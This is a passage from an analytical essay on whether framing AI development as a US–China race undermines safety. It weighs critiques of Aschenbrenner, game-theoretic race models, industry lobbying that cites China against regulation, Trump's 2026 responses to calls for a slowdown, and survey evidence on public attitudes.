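In July 2024 a critic used Sears's dissertation to argue that Aschenbrenner was promoting the kind of account that had led to failure before. According to the critic, Aschenbrenner treats the United States, or at best the free world, as the thing to protect and China as the existential threat. A humanity securitization would treat humanity as the thing to protect and superintelligence as the threat. The critic counted 31 uses of "national security" in *Situational Awareness* and 6 of "humanity". Of 7 uses of "existential", 3 referred to an "existential race" with China, and only 1 clearly referred to a risk to humanity from AI.

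These counts show the emphasis, but they depend on which words are chosen. The chapter on China and the parting thoughts together use "mankind" four times, and "self-destruction" appears five times in the China chapter alone. That chapter also describes new means of mass death as "the greatest existential risk posed by AGI", a danger to everyone whichever country wins. A count also cannot show which danger a writer considers worse, or how readers responded. The structure of the plan is better evidence for the critic, because nearly every precaution Aschenbrenner recommends depends on an American lead, and he accepts that without one the United States would "almost certainly race".

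The critic's best argument is that a government may struggle to use its lead for safety once it has one. To build the lead, it must convince officials that national survival depends on speed, and it must then convince the same people to slow down. Past races suggest that this is hard. The Manhattan Project continued after the Allies learned that Germany had no bomb, and in the late 1950s American officials worried about a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union when the United States was ahead. An agency that had spent years preparing for a close race with China might not recognize that it had a two-year lead.

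Other parts of the critique are weaker. The critic suggested that AI at this level might be so expensive that only a mobilized state could fund it, in which case calls for mobilization would help create the race they describe. But companies have since invested enormous sums for commercial reasons. The critic also fairly complained that Aschenbrenner dismisses a pause as "clearly not the way" with little argument. The critic pointed out that Baruch and Gromyko were negotiating over a weapon that one side already had, whereas nobody yet has superintelligence and neither country can be sure of getting it first. That should make restraint easier to agree on now than in 1946, though less so as one country pulls ahead.

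### Speaking for humanity

Sears wanted governments to adopt what he called existential security, a policy centered on humanity's survival. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, credit him with thinking harder about security than others who study existential risk, but they regard his proposal as a securitizing move with dangers of its own. Describing humanity as one vulnerable group can obscure that some people create extreme risks and others bear them. Risks are also more distant and uncertain than threats, so emergency measures against them may spread widely and never end. Hobson and Corry's example is Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention might make civilization easy to destroy, which led him to discuss surveillance of the entire planet.

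They also doubt that the habits of national security can simply be extended to the whole world. Those habits developed around sovereign states, and someone would have to decide what humanity needs and which measures are justified. Hobson and Corry fear that this would be a global elite pursuing "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". The Soviet government saw the Baruch Plan in much this way, as an attempt to make the American nuclear monopoly permanent in the name of international control. Beijing could be similarly suspicious of a body that restricted the training of powerful models to protect humanity if the restrictions preserved an American lead. Vuori describes macrosecuritization by a state as a bid for a major-power position, which applies as much to China, whose leaders speak of a "shared future for humankind", as to the United States. Sears acknowledged the problem in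 a 2020 exchange that Belfield quotes, admitting that his own work was "guilty of papering-over difference".

Hobson and Corry's argument implies that a government can pursue a rivalry in humanity's name, though it doesn't show that national framing is any safer. Critics of national-security framing therefore need to look at what a proposal would do as well as whom its supporters say it would protect.

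### Did the framing cause the failures?

Sears's definition makes part of his conclusion hard to disprove. If a macrosecuritization counts as a failure only when states have done too little about a danger, then the claim that failure leaves humanity exposed is true by definition. One of the July critic's readers made this objection, and the critic conceded that the point was badly worded and the definition slippery. Researchers can still test the claim that national framing causes failure if they measure the framing and the danger separately. They could use records from the time to establish what leaders thought they were protecting, then count the weapons, accidents or secret programs that followed. The later count matters because a study of biological weapons that stopped at the treaty would miss Biopreparat.

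The reader who objected to the definition was also starting to agree with Aschenbrenner, because political opposition seemed to block any sensible action on AI. This reader thought security officials might have enough influence with Republicans to make a difference. The critic answered that pessimism about one approach doesn't justify a dangerous substitute, and that standards, testing and ordinary regulation don't require securitizing AI. In September 2026, 17 senators sent a letter asking for an agreement with China, which suggests that an argument based on shared danger has some support in Washington. That argument may not need to displace national security altogether. Lewis-Jones wants existential security to replace the present nuclear order, but thinks it will succeed only if states present it as in their own national interest.

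The 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons illustrates this. Sears counted nonproliferation among the successes, while Aschenbrenner cites it as proof that American power makes such regimes work. Both have a point, because the treaty reduced a danger to everyone and also protected the privileges of the countries that already had the bomb. Belfield adds the limits on anti-ballistic missiles as another example of cooperation between great powers, and the superpowers had national reasons for those too. If the successful cases served both humanity and national interests, they can't show that leaders put humanity first.

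The small number of cases is also a problem. Sears had ten, and one of the three he studied closely was unfinished. That leaves three conditions to explain two completed cases, and the cases differ in other ways that might matter more. Atomic bombs were far more useful to the states that had them than germ weapons were. Chemical companies could replace ozone-damaging gases at modest cost, while no country could replace coal and oil so cheaply. The theory that great powers give up what they can spare would correctly predict most of these outcomes without reference to framing.

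Rivalry could also have caused both the national framing and the failure to act. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) traces the failure of atomic control to an international system built around states, in which policymakers tend to "eternalize" dangers to the world. Sears's theory allows for this explanation, since it says the distribution of power helps determine which account leaders accept. In the atomic case, at least, rivalry seems to have been the deeper cause. Stalin had started building a bomb before Baruch was appointed, and he probably would not have let foreign inspectors into his closed country, however generously the Americans described their purpose. Different beliefs in Washington might have produced a better offer, but they probably would not have produced an agreement.

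Beliefs had more effect where a government could act alone. Nixon ended the American biological weapons program during the Cold War, though the Soviet Union had given nothing in return. His advisers had come to see the weapons themselves as a danger to the United States, so the rivalry no longer seemed a reason to keep them. An American AI company or regulator could likewise adopt a precaution that doesn't require China's consent, if officials judge it by the danger it prevents and not only by its effect on the race.

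## How fear of losing changes the choice between speed and caution

Economists and political scientists have used race models to study whether fear of losing makes rivals accept more danger, as critics of national-security framing expect. In these models, each side chooses between speed and caution based on what it expects its rival to do. The models are useful for working out when talk about China would make someone less careful, but they can't show whether it has, because they rest on assumptions rather than data.

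### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended, so a level of 0.7 means a 30 percent chance of disaster.

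A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how bad the team considers a rival's safe win. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. Because enmity is measured relative to a disaster, a government's enmity falls if it comes to think better of its rival or worse of the disaster. Convincing officials that loss of control could kill everyone would therefore have the same effect in the model as better relations with China.

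The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where none of them can gain by changing its own choice alone. Lower enmity reduces the risk in every version of the model, and more teams usually increase it. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and both e and µ equal 1, the formulas give a 50 percent chance of disaster with two teams and 80 percent with five. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model with a similar result, in which dividing an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed. However, if each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to beat many rivals than to beat one.

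Armstrong and his coauthors were surprised to find that giving teams more information can make disaster more likely. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if the teams learn their own capabilities, and stays at 67 percent if they also learn each other's. A team that discovers it is only slightly ahead has a strong reason to cut corners.

That result depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. They call a race decisive if a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. It is riskier for rivals to know each other's capabilities than to keep them private, but only in highly decisive races. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940,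 when estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, physicists in several countries still published important results. By 1942 American and British officials were confident that a bomb was feasible, and the United States greatly increased its spending and took more risks. Emery-Xu and his coauthors attribute the change to decisiveness, but the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which would have raised enmity.

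Officials who use national-security framing could therefore raise enmity by saying that a Chinese victory would be intolerable, and raise perceived decisiveness by saying that whoever gets there first will win everything. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can add to the danger.

### An illustration with two equal sides

A simpler version of the model shows how much enmity can matter. Its numbers are illustrative and do not estimate any real risk. Two equally capable sides each choose a level of caution, s, from 0 to 1. A side wins with probability 1/2 + k × (its rival's caution − its own). Here k measures how much being less careful improves a side's chances. If k = 1, a side whose caution is 0.1 below its rival's wins 60 percent of the time. The chance of avoiding disaster equals the winner's caution, and the payoffs are the same as before.

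Suppose both sides have chosen the same level of caution, s, and one considers reducing its caution by a tiny amount, d. Its chance of winning rises by kd. Winning is worth s to it on average, while a rival's win is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es and the expected gain is kd × es. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases disaster is now more likely by d, so the expected loss is d/2. The sides stop cutting caution when the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = 1/(2ke), or at full caution if that number is above 1. Armstrong's formula for two uninformed teams is the same, with 1/µ in place of k.

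With k = 1, the results are:

| Enmity of side A | Enmity of side B | Caution of A | Caution of B | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 37.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 36% |

When both sides become more fearful, neither gains an advantage, because each still wins half the time. At an enmity of 0.8, each side's average payoff is 0.375, compared with 0.6 if both had remained fully cautious. Enmity has no effect until it passes a threshold, 0.5 in this example, so a speech that raised it from 0.2 to 0.4 would do no harm, but one that raised it from 0.5 to 0.8 would do a great deal.

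The last row is the most relevant to American rhetoric. Only A has become more fearful, but B also reduces its caution, from 1 to 0.7. B is now less likely to win if it stays careful, and a victory by the reckless A is more likely to end in disaster, so B has more reason to try to win. American fear of China could therefore make Chinese developers less careful even if Beijing thought no worse of the United States than before. Emery-Xu and colleagues found a similar effect when they assumed that autocracies care less about disasters. A democracy chose less safety when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy.

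### When caution helps a side win

All of this assumes that k is positive, meaning that caution slows a side down. If k is negative, caution improves a side's chance of winning and also makes its victory safer. Each side then does best by choosing full caution, whatever its rival does and however much it fears losing. The claim that safety helps America beat China therefore depends on whether k is negative.

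Researchers who expect a dangerous race usually assume that k is positive. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), competition forces each country toward minimum safety, provided that alignment work slows capability growth. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the cost of safety testing an "alignment tax". Those who see safety as an advantage assume the opposite, and both groups can be right about different safety measures.

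Long tests before release, pauses, and the use of scarce chips for alignment research plausibly slow development. Requiring a person to approve each strike adds seconds that an army may want to save. But protecting model weights from theft preserves a lead, and customers and generals have reason to prefer a system that does what they ask. Some precautions also save time by preventing failures, as OpenAI's forced pauses and cancelled release suggest. Whether a precaution seems worthwhile also depends on the period that officials have in mind. A month of testing is a clear loss in a race that ends next month, but it may be a gain over five years if it prevents an accident that would have closed a laboratory.

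A government that mainly wants to win therefore has good reason to pay for secure weights and reliable products, and to resist tests and pauses. If preventing loss of control requires tests and pauses, the argument that safety is an advantage will be weakest when the danger is greatest. The argument is strongest for measures that a self-interested developer might take even if nobody mentioned China. Fear of China could still increase funding for those measures. Budgets are fixed in the models, but a frightened Congress might pay for security that a company would underfund.

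Safety research can also lead people to take risks they would otherwise have avoided. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies rivals that avoid the riskiest version of a technology. If researchers make that version somewhat safer, the rivals may start using it, and the total danger may fall by less than expected or even rise. An army that would never deploy a drone that misidentifies one target in ten might deploy one that misidentifies one in fifty. This is a reason to ask how a government will use a safety improvement before counting it as a gain.

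### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Anthropic wants the United States to have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, well above the present one. It expects that lead to give democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules for frontier AI. Armstrong's model supports the idea that a longer lead allows more caution. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A team with a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.8. If its enmity rises to 1, the same lead produces a safety level of only 0.4. If a campaign for a longer lead works by making Americans more afraid of China, the added enmity could therefore cancel much of the caution that the lead would allow.

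In that formula the leader's caution depends on the team in second place, which would probably also be American. In Anthropic's favorable scenario for 2028, all the frontier labs are in the United States. A two-year lead over China would not give any of them a lead over the others, so a lab that slowed down alone would still lose customers to its American competitors. The lead would mainly give time to the American government, which could require every American lab to slow down together. Anthropic is probably right that governments are more willing to regulate when the rival is far behind. But its favorable scenario has the American lead still growing in 2028 and doesn't mention anyone using that lead to slow down.

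Four months after that scenario appeared, the company's chief executive called for slower development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when competing firms would slow down voluntarily. In their model, disaster becomes possible when the leading firm exceeds the level of capability that people can manage safely, which rises at a steady rate. If the risk of disaster is low, both firms race. If it is high, the leader may race to a chosen distance beyond the safe level and then pause until either safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint can be an equilibrium, and the outcome depends largely on what each firm expects the other to do. Fast progress in safety research makes restraint easier, while hidden capabilities make it harder because a firm can build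 a bigger lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh think these results might also apply to the United States and China.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is more pessimistic. It argues that a shared disaster would hurt each side just as much whoever caused it, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect the decision to wait or deploy. The difference seems to be whether waiting reduces the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader makes disaster less likely by pausing, but a country gains nothing from pausing if its rival will cause the same disaster instead. Convincing a government that AI is dangerous may therefore not slow it down unless it also believes that its own restraint would reduce the danger.

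A lead also affects the country that is behind. Stafford and colleagues found that a laggard waits if it is only moderately hostile or has little capability, and the race then becomes more dangerous if it catches up. A very hostile laggard that is fairly close to the leader may gamble on technology it doesn't understand, and in that case catching up lowers the shared risk. A medium lead over a very hostile rival might therefore be the most dangerous of all, while a long enough lead could make gambling pointless. Nobody knows whether a lead of 12 to 24 months is long enough to do that.

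The size of a lead may also affect the chance of a deal. Anthropic thinks safety talks with China are most promising when the United States is far ahead. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) modeled a deal in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. When the rewards for coming first are high, the deal prevents a race only if the gap between the two falls within certain ranges, so a larger American lead would not always make agreement easier.

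A country also has to know that it is ahead before it can safely relax. During the missile-gap scare, Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the United States built its own as fast as it could. By 1961, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is much harder to count than missiles. Tests of what AI can do are also imprecise, so Washington and Beijing could easily disagree about who is ahead.

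Espionage can also shorten a lead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a study by the philosopher Toby Ord, who concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that important ideas would leak even under security as tight as Los Alamos's. Ord therefore rejects plans to leave safety work until just before the most powerful systems arrive, because rivals would be close behind, leaving little time for it. Soviet spying probably sped up the Soviet bomb by a year or two, about as long as the whole lead Anthropic wants.

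### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against racing to build superintelligence even if the United States can get ahead. They accept, for the sake of argument, two assumptions behind the case for racing: that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. If so, they argue, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack data centers or chip factories before the project was finished.

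The United States could avoid a Chinese attack if China didn't understand what superintelligence would mean, but then China wouldn't be racing. It could also hide the project, though the data centers and their electricity use would probably give it away. Or China might not attack because it expected to win, but then the race would be very close, and the United States wouldn't have the lead that was supposed to give it time for safety. Better protection against theft doesn't solve the problem, because China has more reason to attack if it can't keep up by stealing the model weights.

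Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage would require AI to improve very quickly, which would leave the least time to learn to control it. If the project succeeded, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over other Americans that the United States had over China, which might destroy the democracy the project was meant to protect.

The argument works well against plans like Aschenbrenner's, which depend on a decisive advantage. It is weaker against Anthropic's position, because Anthropic doesn't expect the competition to have a finish line and hopes to extend the American lead mainly by restricting China's access to chips and American models. Katzke and Futerman also distinguish a race to superintelligence from keeping a general technological lead. Still, Anthropic expects AI to shift the military balance and describes an "overwhelming" American advantage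 as a deterrent. The closer a lead came to being decisive, the more reason China would have to attack it. A lead that wasn't decisive would be safer to hold, but the US would have less reason to take risks for it.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma and not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma each side does best to race whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma each prefers to hold back if the other will, and races only because it expects the other to race. In their example, each side gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual way, their printed table gives the 2 to the side that held back, but restraint would then be the best choice even against a rival that raced, which contradicts their text.)

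With these numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. That supports their view that countries could rely on imperfect inspections. But the result depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 9 instead of 2, a government should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If it were above 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and trusting the rival would make racing more attractive. Game theory can't settle how large the payoff is. Supporters of a race believe that the first country to reach superintelligence would gain an enormous advantage, while Katzke and Futerman believe that war, loss of control and domestic tyranny would make the victory worth little.

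### Fear that may be justified

A government might race even if it fully understood the danger. Katzke and Futerman imagine that American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't. The leaders also consider Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, so building it is the smaller risk. Suppose, to extend the example, that China would also have a 10 percent chance of losing control, and that American leaders thought Chinese dominance only 40 percent as bad as loss of control. The expected harm from holding back would fall from 20 to about 9 percent, below the 10 percent from building, and restraint would become the better choice. The two choices would be equally risky if the leaders thought Chinese dominance about 44 percent as bad as loss of control.

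Enmity can be higher for reasons other than framing. Emery-Xu and colleagues give two sources of enmity, an existing rivalry between the countries and the real harm that losing would do. Anthropic's reasons mostly concern real harm. It points to the Communist Party's automated surveillance in Xinjiang and argues that more powerful AI would let a government repress people with fewer human enforcers. It also says that if a Chinese lab had been first to build a model like Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which can find and combine software flaws by itself, Beijing could have used it against American infrastructure. These claims may be wrong or exaggerated, but people can check them against evidence. Framing is to blame only for American enmity beyond what the evidence supports.

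In the models, justified fear reduces caution exactly as much as exaggerated fear does. Critics therefore can't show that officials have been misled just by showing that they accept more risk, nor can defenders justify that risk just by showing that the fear is reasonable. If officials take more risks after hearing an argument about China, critics still have to rule out that the officials had learned something new about what China was doing. The risk of holding back also depends on whether China is racing, and Rendall and colleagues think it does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, American leaders who assume that it is may be overestimating that risk, even if they are right about what a Chinese victory would mean.

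Governments can also make a race safer without changing what the rivals think of each other. In the example with two equal sides, halving k from 1 to 0.5 restores full caution even at maximum enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggested steering research toward methods that offer little reward for taking risks. Requiring every company's frontier models to pass the same safety tests before sale would work similarly, because a company that skipped the tests could not sell its model. The rule would do less to restrain a government building a model for its own use.

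## How competition with China is used against safety rules

A law requiring every American company to pass the same safety tests would need votes in Congress, where opponents would say it helps China. Safety advocates will find this objection hard to answer if they have themselves argued that America must stay ahead.

Suppose a senator supports testing because a faulty or stolen model would benefit China. An opponent can accept that goal, claim that testing would delay each new model by three months, and ask what the country gets in return. The senator can't answer that testing would prevent an accident that hurts both countries equally, because that wouldn't change the American lead. House Speaker Mike Johnson came close to the opponent's position in September 2026, when he said he wanted "some guardrails" but wouldn't accept losing the American edge over China, "because that would be a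 national security threat" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

In their 2018 paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of talking about a race from those of running one, and argued that the talk could do harm even if nobody was racing. A government that thinks it is losing has little patience for careful debate about a technology, and its rival may take the talk as a reason to start racing. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh describes the idea that the US and China are racing toward a decisive strategic advantage as a fiction, but fears that it could become self-fulfilling.

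### What companies have said since 2018

American technology companies cited competition with China to resist regulation before AI safety was a major issue in Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this argument to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, said that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. The article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, so it doesn't independently support Ó hÉigeartaigh's view, but much of its evidence is public.

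In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its suggestions for a national AI plan. It mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that OpenAI also argued that state AI laws could weaken national security, and that Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Later in 2025 OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would help China gain "global AI superiority".

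People have also used the goal of beating China to justify opposite policies. The Biden administration restricted chip sales to keep China from reaching advanced AI first. Nvidia, which makes the chips, argued that America wins by selling its technology to the world, and David Sacks, President Trump's first AI adviser, preferred that Chinese AI run on American chips. Because the same goal can be used to argue for both restricting and selling chips, it alone can't show that a safety rule is a mistake.

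Lobbyists have clearly used competition with China to argue against safety rules, but there is less evidence that this argument has defeated them. California's legislature passed SB 1047 despite warnings about China. Governor Newsom vetoed it, objecting mainly that it singled out the largest models whether or not people used them in risky settings. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation said America would lose to China without it, but the Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1.

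Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order is a better example for the critics. The White House said that the order's "onerous" requirements threatened American technological leadership, but Trump had already promised during the campaign to repeal it. A week after the revocation, Sacks said that the order had "hamstrung" American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. By then he could cite a powerful new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but it came out on the day Trump revoked the order, so it can hardly have caused the decision.

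### Trump's replies in September 2026

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. The next day, reporters in Ireland asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. He answered that the United States was ahead of China and said, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins."

Trump went further on social media on September 14. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) quotes posts in which he dismissed the idea that AI might take over the world and said the only guardrail it needed was a strong and smart president. He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Reuters' *Trump says there is a ‘sick conspiracy’ against AI, data centers* (2026) also reports his claim that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL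 and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. Trump said that only China was happy about the campaign against AI.

Most of these reasons don't depend on China. A president who believes the danger is a hoax would have no reason to accept burdensome precautions even if America had no rival. Still, China was the first reason Trump gave when reporters asked about a slowdown. The posts show that Trump found the China argument useful, but they can't show that he would have accepted regulation without it.

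By this time, some of the companies that had promoted the China argument were resisting it. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", eighteen months after OpenAI had cited that pressure to support its requests to the White House. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) also lists leaders at Google among the supporters of a coordinated slowdown. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed with Trump that people were too alarmed. Companies may have helped to make the China argument popular, but they could not stop others from using it after their own positions changed.

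Sacks, who by then co-chaired a White House advisory council, told the AI leaders that they could slow down without the government. If they were afraid of superintelligence, he wrote, they could "agree not to build it." Sacks may only have been challenging them to prove they meant what they said, but his answer is hard to reconcile with Trump's. If a slowdown would let China win, it would do so whether companies chose it or Congress required it, so an official who worried mainly about China should have urged the companies not to slow down at all.

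Congress did little in response. Johnson proposed one big meeting with industry leaders, while Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, complained that Republicans had sent members home for the rest of the month. Superville and Tang note that even narrow bills have failed over the years, and they attribute this to a general reluctance to regulate technology companies. Garekar thought major legislation was unlikely before a serious incident.

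### Do safety rules cost America ground?

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, offers the most detailed reply to the China argument. He calls the policy of giving up safety rules to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters expect to win first and regulate later. Abiri argues that each country's deregulation encourages the others to deregulate, which leaves them all less safe. The policy would make sense only if an early lead lasted, safety rules slowed companies enough to matter, and the country that came first were safer despite having fewer safeguards.

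Abiri disputes the idea of a lasting lead, citing a ranking based on users' preferences between chatbots. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had around ten times as much computing power as China and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes the convergence to falling costs, open publication, and researchers taking their knowledge to new jobs.

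These figures probably exaggerate the convergence, because scores bunch together once the best models approach full marks on a test, even if one model is more capable. Estimates from late 2026 still put American labs six to nine months ahead. Abiri is right that such a lead is short, but both sides can use that point. A lead of a few months may not justify much danger, but slow regulation could also erase it.

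On the cost of rules, Abiri's examples come mostly from other industries:

- Britain's financial regulator lets selected companies test new products under supervision, in what it calls a sandbox. This cut the time they needed to get authorization by 40 percent.
- A review of 58 international studies found that strict but flexible environmental rules tend to encourage innovation.
- The US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to 9.9 months after a further reform in 2012, while approvals rose.

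The examples show that a well-run regulator can be much faster than a badly run one, but not that companies move faster with regulation than without it. The British companies were avoiding the usual procedure, and they may have been unusually promising because the regulator had chosen them. Abiri also cites a survey in which 57 percent of institutional investors said clear rules would do most to help a market grow, but the market was for digital assets such as cryptocurrencies.

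The strongest argument that safety rules would erode the American lead starts with its length of six to nine months, which is shorter than even the improved drug review. If AI models speed up the research that produces their successors, an early delay could grow, because a company that gets a good model later will also start its next round of research later. The rules may hurt small companies most. Abiri concedes that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and that 90 percent of small banks reported higher compliance costs. A rule that binds only Americans would also not slow a Chinese competitor.

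But a company can train its next model while a regulator examines the last one, so a review before release doesn't have to delay research by as long as the review takes. The company would lose some sales during the review and have less money for computing power. Chinese companies also face delays. Since August 2023 China has required security assessments of AI services offered to the public, and Baidu waited about six months for clearance to release its chatbot Ernie Bot. Beijing dropped a general licensing requirement from the draft rules, apparently to help its companies, but kept the assessments and strict controls on content. By March 2025, 346 services had completed registration. Abiri cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who blames Europe's lag mainly on fragmented capital markets and on its bankruptcy, immigration and labor laws, rather than on the strict digital laws often presented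 as a warning to American legislators.

The effect of a safety rule therefore depends on what it requires. Required tests that run alongside development would probably add little cost, close to the 1 or 2 percent that Astral Codex Ten estimated. A required pause in training would directly delay development, and Abiri's evidence doesn't show otherwise. Opponents of regulation have their strongest case against a pause that binds only one country, and a much weaker one against a requirement to publish test results.

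Abiri's last argument is that deregulation harms national security even if it saves time. In the near term, it removes rules that help counter foreign disinformation by requiring labels on AI-made content and holding companies liable. Within a few years, according to Abiri, weak oversight could let small groups use AI to design biological weapons. In the longer term, countries in a hurry might deploy systems they can't control. A rival can also benefit from a dangerous American model without matching American research, by copying one that leaks. Abiri mistakenly gives Llama 3 as an example of a leak. Meta published that model's weights deliberately, and the leak involved the first LLaMA model in 2023, though foreign users got the weights in both cases.

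Supporters of faster AI development argue that democracies must build the most powerful AI first so that it reflects their values. Abiri replies that a country that builds it first without safeguards may quickly lose control of it. Another objection is that regulation might delay safety researchers' access to the advanced models they need to study. Abiri responds by citing the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to resume recombinant DNA experiments under graded containment rules. Research continued for decades without a known public health accident.

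These arguments are plausible, but they rest on reasoning about what could happen, and Abiri doesn't compare the harm in countries with stricter and looser AI rules. The article also argues against people who would abandon oversight until America has won the race, so someone who wants one federal law in place of fifty state laws can accept most of it.

### What the public wants

Many Americans care about leading in AI, and many wrongly think China is ahead. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026 for *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Forty-three percent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI (54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats), and another 34 percent said it was somewhat important. Thirty-six percent thought China was more advanced, while 12 percent thought the United States was.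 RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* also reports broad support for leading. A warning about falling behind will therefore sound believable to many voters.

People can want their country to lead in AI and still want strict rules. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 in the United States and 2,036 in China. They used a conjoint experiment, in which each person compares pairs of made-up proposals whose features vary at random, to measure how much each feature affects the choice. The proposals favored either safety or innovation, gave authority to either governments or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. The questions covered AI at work, in policing and in war.

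Across the seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it favored safety over innovation, about four times the effect of either of the other two features. Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety. Chinese respondents leaned the same way, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). Both groups preferred government authority to company self-regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones, while Americans showed no clear preference. People with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs put less weight on safety relative to innovation, which may matter because legislators and their advisers mostly come from that group.

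The proposals didn't mention a rival, so the study can't show whether Americans would still prefer safety if they thought it would help China. An older experiment, described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, comes closer to testing this. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018 and published the results in 2019. One group read that America should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. A second read that an arms race could cause a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk. A third read a similar warning with an appeal to common humanity from Stephen Hawking, and a control group read no message. All participants then said how far they agreed with investing more in military AI and with cooperating with China.

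Only the message quoting Musk had a clear effect, lowering agreement with military investment by 27 percent. The nationalist message about staying ahead changed little. Such messages may be weak, or this one may have added little because Zhang and Dafoe had already told all the participants, including the control group, that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Many people also saw no conflict between the two policies, as 29 percent of those who supported cooperation also supported military investment.

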